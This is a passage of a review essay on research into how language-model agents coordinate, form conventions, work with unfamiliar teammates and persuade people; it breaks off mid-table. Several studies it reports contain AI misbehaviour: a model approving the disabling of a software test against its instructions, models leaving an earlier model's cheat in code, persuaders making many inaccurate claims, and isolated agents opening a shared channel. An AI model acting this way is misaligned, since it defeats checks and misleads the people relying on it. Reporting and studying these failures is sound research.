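Suppose the committed agents use M and everyone else uses Q. Ben, an ordinary agent, loses 50 points whenever he meets a committed agent. A single failure among many successes may not change his behaviour, but several in a row fill his record with M, and he tries it himself. If he then meets another agent who has done the same, both gain 100 points and have a reason to stay with M. With too few committed agents, successes with Q push the failures out of Ben's record before this can happen. When the fraction of committed agents exceeds a threshold, called the critical mass, the whole population switches to M.

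Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass for both names. They call a name strong if a population starting from scratch tends to settle on it, and they call its rival weak.

| Model | Population | Agents needed to overturn the strong name | Agents needed to overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
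| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the weak name without outside pressure. The Llama-3-70B figures are the least comparable because its agents remembered only three interactions and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten.

In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B switched to a minority's convention when the minority made up 20% of the group. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B switched at 30%, and Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini at 40%. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B did not switch even at 40%, the largest minority tested. Bin Tareaf puts the critical mass for humans at 21 to 25%, a range based on a single experiment.

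Later work by the group that ran the first experiments shows that the threshold varies even for one language model. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used names for emotions as the conventions and modeled very large populations mathematically. For one pair of words, a minority of 3% was enough to move a population of DeepSeek agents from the first word to the second, while the reverse took more than 63%.

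This makes indirect routes possible. Suppose it takes 50% of the population to replace A with B, but 15% to replace A with C and 20% to replace C with B. A committed group making up 20% of the population can then establish B by promoting C first. Flint and colleagues found such routes, including some to words that no minority could establish directly. But fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents across both stages.

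### Influence without arguments

The committed agents change other agents' choices, as a persuader tries to, but they give no reasons, know nothing about their listeners and never adapt. A one-line program that prints M on every turn would do just as well, so the result is not evidence that the model playing this part has any skill at persuasion.

The size of the critical mass mainly reflects how readily the ordinary agents change their minds and how strong the two names are. The habit of switching after a failure allows a population to agree, but it also lets a minority overturn the agreement. Of the four models above, Llama-2-70B was the slowest to reach consensus and needed by far the largest minority to abandon it. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible that agents who adapt quickly to partners are also easy to sway. That would link coordination skill to susceptibility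 but leave open whether good coordinators are good at influencing others.

Majorities can also exert pressure without arguments. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how an agent's chance of adopting an opinion depends on the balance of opinion in its group. For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500 agents.

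In persuasion by argument, too, a listener might give way after hearing the same claim five times, so a test that counts changed minds may overstate the speaker's skill. Adding a control speaker that only repeats its position would show how much the arguments add. Indirect tipping does require some skill, but it is the skill of whoever directs the committed agents and has to work out which intermediate word to promote and when to move on.

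An agent's position in a network can also give it influence. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents choosing between two words. Querying a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so they used tables of how often GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 chose each word after each possible record of past interactions. The tables came from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025).

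In the most unequal network, a few agents, called hubs, had dozens of neighbours while about half had only four or five. The median critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents sat:

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass |
|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% |
| Random positions | 16% |
| Agents with few neighbours | 35% |

Hubs had about 12 times as many interactions as the least connected agents, so a committed agent in a hub could cause many more failures in the same time. The agents' behaviour was identical in all three cases, so this is unusually clear evidence that influence can vary greatly with no difference in skill. For most of the models, populations were also easier to overturn when connected in a network than when everyone could meet everyone, but Llama populations became harder to move away from the strong name.

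Network shape also affects coordination. With three of the four models, consensus took longer in sparse networks, in one case 12 times as long. But Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed in large populations where everyone could meet everyone, and always agreed when each had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues kept four neighbours per agent but reshuffled them before every interaction, the agents no longer agreed. The same agents can therefore pass or fail a coordination test depending on whom they meet.

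### Descriptions that get shorter

The naming game leaves very little room for skill, since each move is a single word from a list. Repeated reference games leave more. A speaker and a listener see the same small set of objects in different orders, and only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes it, the listener picks an object, and both find out whether the choice was right. Each object is the target several times.

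Human speakers typically start with long descriptions and shorten them as they learn what the listener understands, while the pair's accuracy rises. For example, one speaker first described a waterbed as "the mattress that is filled with liquid" and later wrote "the liquid-filled mattress". The pair also stops introducing new words for an object, which distinguishes a convention from a run of short messages. Shortening descriptions this way draws on a form of theory of mind, because the speaker has to judge which words the listener no longer needs.

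Earlier language models did not do this unprompted. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each game used the names of four related household items, and each item was the target six times over 24 turns. Speakers could not use any part of the item's name, and GPT-4o-mini played the listener. The models' messages often grew longer over the game, and the models kept introducing new words. An earlier study with images, which Hua and colleagues describe, found the same weakness when models spoke but nearly human performance when they listened, so within one game they could understand conventions better than they could form them.

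The published human trend describes people who form conventions rather than everyone who played. Hua and colleagues recruited 200 people as speakers and excluded 35.5% of them because they kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the rules required it. The remaining speakers averaged 17.3 characters per message by the end of the game. The excluded speakers were wordier and less successful.

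### Two ways to train the skill

Hua and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama on the scripts of television series, where characters often introduce a person or thing with a long phrase and use a shorter one later. The researchers used about 11,000 examples to teach the models to prefer the short phrase to a repeat of the long one, and another 10,000 to teach them to prefer the long phrase at the first mention, when the listener can't yet know the short one. The models also learned to produce a special marker before mentioning something again.

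Gemma's messages then shrank by 26% over the reference game, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Meanwhile, accuracy rose and both models reused more of their earlier words. Neither model had practised reference games in training. Their scores on a test of general capability barely moved (+0.2 points for Gemma and −0.8 for Llama), so a general improvement can't explain the change.

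In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to form conventions without using human examples. Copies of Gemma-3-12B played simulated games with four images. On each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions, and a listener model guessed the target from each. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess. For example, if "two kites over a beach" and "the beach" both work and "the sky" fails, the speaker learns to prefer "the beach" to the other two.

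The researchers tested the trained speaker with human listeners. Over the games with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its success rate rose by 16% (the abstract gives 15%). With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, listeners responded 52% faster to descriptions of photographs and 35% faster to descriptions of tangrams.

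Both parts of the training goal were necessary. A speaker trained only on success made its messages 7% longer over the game. When the speaker was trained only to be brief, a GPT-5-mini listener guessed at close to chance level. These results suggest an explanation for the original failure. People have a reason to be brief because typing takes effort, but a model has none unless its training penalizes length. Vaduguru and colleagues also cite earlier findings that training on human feedback tends to make answers longer.

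### Fluent but long-winded

For several reasons, the evidence doesn't show that persuasion and coordination are separate skills, even if a model writes well enough to change people's minds but can't settle on a short name for a dustpan.

In these games, a good joint outcome is a correct guess, and untrained models did well by that standard. Gemma-3-12B in its ordinary instruction-tuned form described photographs successfully to human listeners without shortening its messages, and the trained models in the study by Hua and colleagues came close to the originals' accuracy but didn't match it. The untrained models were inefficient, but they weren't told to be efficient, and their payoff didn't depend on it.

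A failure to shorten may also reflect a habit rather than a missing ability. About a third of the human speakers also failed to shorten, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they can't coordinate. Hua and colleagues found that neither instructions nor worked examples helped the models much, which is some evidence that they lack the ability. But if training on television dialogue is enough to produce shortening in a completely different game, the model probably had most of the ability already.

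Even if the failure were a true lack of skill, it would only be a single dissociation, which is weak evidence that the two skills are separate. Neither training study measured persuasion. Testing Gemma's persuasion before and after training would have been more informative, especially since its general capability hardly changed.

The results do support the narrower claim that efficient communication doesn't simply follow from general capability. Hua and colleagues also asked models to complete replies from real customer-service-style conversations, and had GPT-4o judge how concisely they referred to things already mentioned. Among replies with a clear verdict, the untrained Gemma-2-9B was at least as concise as the human writer in 71.9% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 66.0%. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much more capable overall, were 63.8% and 59.0%. In Hanabi, however,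 the more capable models generally scored higher. Tests of coordination can therefore rank models differently, and a low correlation between persuasion and any one of them could reflect the choice of test.

Efficient communication isn't always cooperative. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to achieve its aim in few words might recommend a product without mentioning important drawbacks. An agent that can judge what a listener doesn't need to hear could use the same skill to deceive.

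All these results come from models released by 2025, so we don't know whether the strongest models of 2026 still fail to shorten their descriptions. Recent agents seem able to form conventions when they have a use for them. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were supposed to work in isolation discovered a shared channel and developed conventions for communicating and coordinating within hours.

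## Teamwork with unfamiliar partners

A shop's delivery agent may have to work with a haulier's agent that another company built. The two have never trained together, hold different information, and have not agreed in advance how to communicate. This is the ad hoc teamwork problem, which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues defined in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). People in a team usually practise together, and engineers usually give robots a common protocol. An ad hoc team player has to cooperate with many types of teammate without this preparation.

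Researchers test an agent's teamwork by pairing it with many unfamiliar partners and averaging the teams' scores. But a low average may only mean that the partners were weak. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on this kind of teamwork, therefore divides each score by an estimate of the best score any agent could reach with the same partner. For example, an agent would receive 0.9 for scoring 18 with a weak partner if the estimated best were 20, but only 0.6 for scoring 60 with a stronger partner if the estimated best were 100.

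### Inferring the partner's type

The usual solution is to start with a list of partner types, use the partner's actions to infer which type it is, and respond accordingly. Suppose Ana and Ben are playing Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and earn points for the dishes they deliver. Ben is either a cook, who mostly fills the pots, or a server, who mostly carries the plates. Ana has never met him and gives each type a probability of 0.5. She expects a cook's first move to be fetching an onion 80% of the time, and a server's 30% of the time. Ben fetches an onion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is a cook becomes:

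(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Suppose the team delivers six dishes when the players do different jobs and two when they do the same job. If the probability that Ben is a cook is 0.73, Ana can expect 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 2 ≈ 4.9 dishes if she serves and about 3.1 if she cooks, so she serves. Ben then picks up a plate, which a cook would do 10% of the time and a server 60%. Updating on this lowers the probability that he is a cook from 0.73 to about 0.31, so Ana should switch to cooking.

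Many language model agents fail at this last step. They correctly estimate what their partner is doing but carry on with a plan that no longer fits. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) call this the belief-action gap in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. Their own agent updates its estimate much as Ana does and interrupts its plan when the partner does something very unlikely under the current estimate. Agents with simpler rules for when to replan could get similar scores, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

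A persuader could use the same kind of inference to work out whether a listener responds better to statistics or personal stories. But the belief-action gap shows that an agent can infer correctly and still respond badly, so two agents that read their partners equally well could differ in how well they coordinate or persuade.

Explicit inference about a partner isn't always necessary either. In *JaxAHT*'s experiments, agents with a built-in model of their partner did better in Overcooked, where the players have to take different roles, but gained little or nothing in a foraging game and did markedly worse in a small version of Hanabi. *JaxAHT* suggests that an agent with memory learns to track its partner when the game requires it, and that an additional training goal can then get in the way. These were small networks trained for a single game, so the result may not extend to language models.

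### Half a map each

Language models can talk to an unfamiliar partner, which should make ad hoc teamwork much easier. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 models and 6×6 mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk in any format for up to 50 turns but could move only when both agreed. Another language model then extracted their route from the conversation. The main score is the share of the distance to the exit that the pair covered. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair ends two steps from the exit, the score is 0.75.

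Each model also solved mazes alone, in one condition with the full map and in another with both half-maps. Combining two half-maps is difficult in itself, and about a third of the models did significantly worse with them than with the full map. Comparing a pair with a single agent that has both half-maps therefore comes closer to isolating how much performance is lost by working with someone else.

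Half the models solved nearly every maze alone when they had the full map, but almost all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. GPT-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it averaged 0.39 and reached the exit in 1% of games. GPT-5 was an exception, averaging 0.99. Larger models usually did better in pairs, but Grok-3 averaged 0.41 and the smaller Grok-3-mini averaged 0.90.

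Many pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one game between two copies of Grok-3, one copy gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The mismatch wasn't obvious because the start, (1,1), and the exit, (5,5), are the same in either order. Across 53 combinations of models, pairs that shared their maps and agreed on the start and the exit tended to get further through the maze (a correlation of 0.69).

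In mixed pairs, it mattered a lot who spoke first:

| Agent that starts | Partner | Average score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

When o3 started, it proposed a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini started, it explained only what the symbols meant, and o3 partly copied its style and planned only the next few moves. In another test, o3 wrote just the opening message, and a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini then replaced it. This improved the result substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the map and couldn't have given away the route. Most likely, o3 helped by providing a convention that the weaker model could follow. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it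 helped to bring in o3.

Hanabi specialists do well with copies of themselves and badly with unfamiliar partners, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse. It scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini started. Two copies of Sonnet sometimes got stuck confirming a move they had already agreed on. They also sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring software couldn't handle, so 0.48 probably understates how well they did.

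Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a distinct capability that current training doesn't develop enough. The results show that being able to solve mazes alone isn't enough to solve them together. But this is a single dissociation, and the paired task may simply be harder. A lone agent could also review its whole route before submitting it, while each of a pair's moves counted as soon as both agents agreed on it, so some of the gap may come from pairs being unable to correct mistakes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's near-perfect score suggests that newer models may find 6×6 mazes too easy to reveal a gap.

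### A teammate who causes trouble

A more recent test covers models released up to October 2026 and applies the solo control to each task individually. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, gave 18 models 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. Each task has three versions:

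- **Alone.** The model has all the facts and works by itself.
- **Baseline.** It works in a team of two to five in which nothing goes wrong. One teammate follows a script and behaves well.
- **Test.** The scripted teammate creates a specific difficulty, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The model does this version three times.

Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score. The scripted teammate has a fixed set of lines. Language models label each message from the tested model, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines the teammate's next line. Any other teammates are language models that respond freely, but they are the same for every tested model. A program checks the final result, for instance by running the team's code.

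The table gives the results for the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the best model with openly available weights (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and the model with the largest drop (DeepSeek V4 Pro). All used their lightest reasoning setting:

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Baseline score | Test score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8 | 76.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 | 21.3 |
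| GPT-6.1 Sol | 236 | 96.8 | 74.5 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 96.7 | 65.3 | 31.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1 | 59.9 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 86.1 | 39.4 | 46.6 |

The top three are too close to rank with confidence, because each score has a margin of error of 3.5 points. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon reached 82.2, the highest score overall. Even the flagship models, which hardly ever failed with a well-behaved team, lost 20 to 32 points when a teammate caused trouble. How much they lost depended heavily on the kind of trouble:

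| Difficulty | What a good teammate does | Average of the five flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate falsifies or hides a result | Reports it to the person responsible | 100 |
| A teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut | Refuses and offers a safe way | 96 |
| A teammate doesn't realise that a fact matters | Asks until it comes out | 88 |
| A senior teammate fixates on a minor problem | Steers the team back in time | 83 |
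| An earlier model has cheated on the task | Repairs the work and tells the team | 81 |
| A need is nobody's job | Notices it and acts | 73 |
| A teammate gets upset and withdraws | Responds and brings them back | 45 |
| A teammate demands a worse deal and threatens to leave | Holds out for the best joint deal | 16 |

### What the solo control removes

Suppose model A can solve 90 of 100 tasks alone and model B can solve 50, and each passes 80% of those when a teammate causes trouble. If neither passes any task that it can't solve alone, A passes 72 tasks in the test and B passes 40. This gap comes entirely from how many tasks each can solve alone. With the solo control, which counts only those tasks, both score 80%. The control removes the most direct way in which general capability raises a teamwork score.

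Using a solo version of each task as a control doesn't fully remove the effect of general capability from the teamwork score. Across 17 models, the score still correlated at 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. One likely reason is that the solo version presents all the facts at once, while teamwork requires a model to pick out the important detail from a long conversation. Newer and larger models tend to be better at this in any setting. Each model also attempted the solo version only once, so a model that solves a task half the time may pass it by luck and then fail with a team for reasons unrelated to teamwork.

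If a persuasion test correlated at 0.8 with the same index, general capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74 between persuasion and teamwork, even with the solo control.

Wu and colleagues argue that teamwork is nevertheless a distinct ability, because models of nearly equal capability can differ by 11 points in their teamwork scores. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are less than a point apart on the index, but Gemini scores 76.6 as a teammate and Fable 65.3. Measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the index uses each model's highest reasoning setting and the teamwork test used the lowest, so Fable's performance may just drop more than Gemini's when both reason less.

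The conflict tasks are the only ones on which more capable models did worse. Scores on these tasks had a correlation of −0.34 with the index, although with 17 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.71 to 0.17. In one task, two groups divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points to the two groups together. When the other group's leader threatened to walk away, Opus accepted a split worth 37. The flagship models found the best deal in every run when working alone and in 84% of runs with a normal teammate, but in only 14% of runs under pressure.

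The conflict score mostly measures whether a model can withstand pressure, so these results are weaker evidence about coordination skill than the scores suggest. A run earns full marks for the best deal, half marks for holding firm without reaching it, and nothing for giving in. Weaker models gained many of their points by holding firm, and capability made no difference to how often a model reached the best deal. Yet deals after giving in were worth 93% of the best possible total on average, compared with 90% for deals after holding firm, so giving in was slightly better if coordination skill means reaching a good joint outcome.

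### When cooperation needs persuasion

Agents that want the same outcome may still disagree about how to reach it, and then one has to change the other's mind. In an early study of ad hoc teams, *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (2013), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues examine an agent that knows more than its teammate and tries to influence the teammate's behaviour for their joint benefit.

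In one game from the maze experiments, Grok-3-mini proposed a correct move and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected. Grok-3-mini identified their confusion about the map, went over the relevant cells again and asked whether Gemini now agreed, which it did. Since Gemini started out opposed, this counts as adversarial persuasion in the broad sense, even though both agents wanted to reach the exit. If Grok-3-mini had given way, the pair would have gone in the wrong direction. Disagreements occurred in about half of the games analysed. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model, so testing a model only with its own copies gives it less practice at resolving them.

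In the teammate benchmark, three of the eight difficulties clearly require the model to persuade a colleague: one who insists on a worse deal, one who has withdrawn, and a senior one who is wasting time. In other failures, the model didn't challenge a request or correct earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 approved a colleague's request to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade this. When models took over a coding task in which an earlier model had cheated, the flagship models failed 56 of 165 runs, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code. The model only had to fix the code and report the cheat, so poor persuasion can't explain these failures.

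Models often recognised the difficulty before they failed. This happened in at least 45% of failed runs across all 18 models, and in 62% for the flagship models. In the conflict tasks, models pushed back at least once in 86% of the runs in which they eventually gave in. By contrast, when a model failed to help a struggling colleague or ask for a missing fact, it had usually not noticed the need, so better persuasion could not have helped in those cases.

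A model that pushes back and then gives in may be bad at persuading or too easy to persuade. The benchmark can't separate these explanations well, because the scripted teammate responds to a message's label, such as "challenges", and not to the quality of its argument. But the pattern across models suggests susceptibility. Models that did better on the other seven difficulties asked about the teammate's needs more often and also gave in more often, and more reasoning made models give in more. With a normal teammate, stronger models gave in less. In the naming game, too, adapting to partners helped a population agree but also made it vulnerable to a stubborn minority.

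### A solo control for persuasion

Persuasion has no obvious solo version. A model can find its way out of a maze alone, but it can't persuade anyone without a listener. The nearest equivalent would test what a model needs to know before it can persuade:

- **Alone.** The model reads what a listener believes and why, and picks the argument most likely to change that listener's mind. The reactions of earlier listeners provide the answer key.
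- **Baseline.** It makes its case to a listener who has no opinion and nothing at stake.
- **Test.** It makes the same case to a listener who starts opposed or who would lose by agreeing.

As in the teammate benchmark, only topics the model passes alone would count. The model's drop in performance from baseline to test would measure how badly it copes with resistance.

A separate group of listeners should read a plain list of the same facts. If the list moves opinion by 6 points and the model moves it by 10, only the remaining 4 points reflect the model's skill at presenting the facts or adapting them to the listener. Some listeners also won't change their minds whoever talks to them. Just as *JaxAHT* corrects for weak partners, a fair persuasion score would correct for these listeners by comparing the model with the best result that any persuader has achieved with similar people.

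The analogy is weakest for deception. A model that doesn't know the best honest argument on a topic may still persuade people with invented facts. The solo control would exclude such topics from the score, although they are among the most important for risk assessment. A test of deception would need a different solo task, such as writing a false story that stays consistent under questioning.

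## Persuading people and other models

Most persuasion experiments have the same basic design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a persuader, while a control group has no conversation or chats about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the persuader's listeners average 58 and the control group averages 48, the effect is 10 points. Researchers need the control group because people may change their answers a little when they hear the same question twice. They use the first rating to adjust for each person's starting point, which makes the estimate more precise.

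*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The effect was 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the statement. The second figure comes closer to measuring adversarial persuasion, although even these participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

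### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Comparison | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion | Llama models with and without a second model that picks their replies | 2.3 |
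| Prompt | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the listener against none | 0.4 |

Post-training is what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Scores on the teammate benchmark, by contrast, followed general capability very closely. Persuasion may therefore depend less on general capability than teamwork does, though computing power is only a rough measure of capability.

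To train for persuasion, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one it scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

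The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best of the eight tested. Two prompts that require close attention to the listener did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Across the eight prompts, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation correlated at 0.76 with its persuasive effect, and each extra claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. The correlation is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99), but other comparisons in the study also link more factual claims to greater persuasion.

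When models made more claims, those claims were usually less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims. Llama-3.1-405B made more false claims when told to make up information, but it did not become more persuasive.

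### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, pitted models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against people with increasing amounts of skill. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The table gives the human persuaders' effect on political attitudes and how far the models were ahead of them:

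| Human persuaders | Background | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | Chosen without regard to skill | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 online workers over four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists at a major championship | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |

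The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

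The AI lost its lead only when the researchers shortened and delayed its messages. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With messages of about 55 words and delays of about 92 seconds, the AI made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

In the last experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Agreeing cost the listener money, so the persuader had to overcome a small conflict of interest. The result may not hold when the listener has much more than a pound to lose.

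The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

### Quantity as a substitute for insight

A Hanabi player can give very few hints, so they have to work out which one will help a particular partner. But a persuader who can make 37 claims in 15 minutes can succeed without knowing anything about the listener. Suppose there are 40 possible claims about a policy, and only two of them would sway a certain listener. A persuader who understands the listener can make just those two. One who picks claims at random has a 24% chance of including at least one of the two with five claims, a 52% chance with 12, and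 over 99% with 37.

The example assumes that a claim persuades by matching the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues note that each claim might instead add a little persuasive effect, or that a long list of claims might make a case look strong. These mechanisms wouldn't require theory of mind either.

Several results suggest that models persuade largely without adapting to the individual listener. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 wrote in advance moved readers by about 7 points, while a conversation moved them by about 10, so roughly two-thirds of the effect did not depend on responding to the individual. Information about the listener added almost nothing. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than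 the ones in which they relied on facts.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6, to fewer than five per conversation, yet they tied with the slowed AI, which made 12. Either they chose better claims or they were doing something else that worked. Using a second model to pick Llama's replies also raised persuasion by more than the added claims can explain. It added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The second model chose each reply based on the conversation so far, so some of the remaining gain may come from adapting to the listener.

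Long messages also complicate any comparison with coordination, because they count against a model in the reference games but help it in persuasion experiments. A model that training has made wordy could therefore look like a strong persuader and a weak coordinator, even if it understands its partners equally well in both. Giving every model the same word limit, as in the slowed condition, would remove this confound.

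### Predicting a reaction and choosing a reply

If persuasion depends on modelling the listener, models that predict reactions well should also be good at choosing what to say. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities with 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and mark the comments that succeed. For each discussion, the researchers picked one comment that succeeded and one that didn't.

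In the first test, the model sees the post and both comments and has to identify the successful one, so guessing would score 50%. In the second, it sees the post and one comment and predicts the belief, emotion and intention in the poster's next reply. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Picks the successful comment | Predicts belief | Predicts emotion | Predicts intention |
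|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (no reasoning) | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 60.0 | 25.8 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro predicts reactions better than its predecessor but is worse at picking the successful comment. Zamani and colleagues take this as a sign that one ability can improve without the other. But with 200 discussions, each score in the first column has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so a drop of 7 points between two models could easily be chance.

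Overall, the results suggest a moderate link. Across the 12 models, the average of the three prediction scores has a correlation of about 0.58 with the score on the first test. Where the researchers tested Qwen both with and without reasoning, this average uses the scores without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.87, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to strong. Larger models also tended to do better on both tests, so general capability may account for much of the link.

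Length is a confounder here too, because the successful comments were 56% longer on average and a rule that always picks the longer comment scores 65.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and three of the smaller models do worse than this rule. The best model beats it by more than 10 points, so it must be using other information as well. A model that recognises persuasive comments may still be poor at writing them. People who post on ChangeMyView have also asked to hear opposing arguments, which makes them easier to persuade than most opponents.

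### A target that only the right facts will move

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, a persuasion game in which saying too much backfires. In the paper, "planning theory of mind" means changing what someone does, rather than only predicting it, by using what that person knows and wants. The game is unrelated to the NeurIPS competition of the same name.

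Suppose Ana wants Ben to choose proposal A from three proposals on AI policy. Ben is a program. He likes fast development, safety and public trust, and gives each proposal a point for every one it increases and takes one away for every one it reduces. Each proposal has three effects. Ana knows all nine, while Ben knows five. Leaving out the effects that change nothing, the game might look like this:

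| Proposal | Ben already knows | Only Ana knows | Ben's score now | Ben's score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
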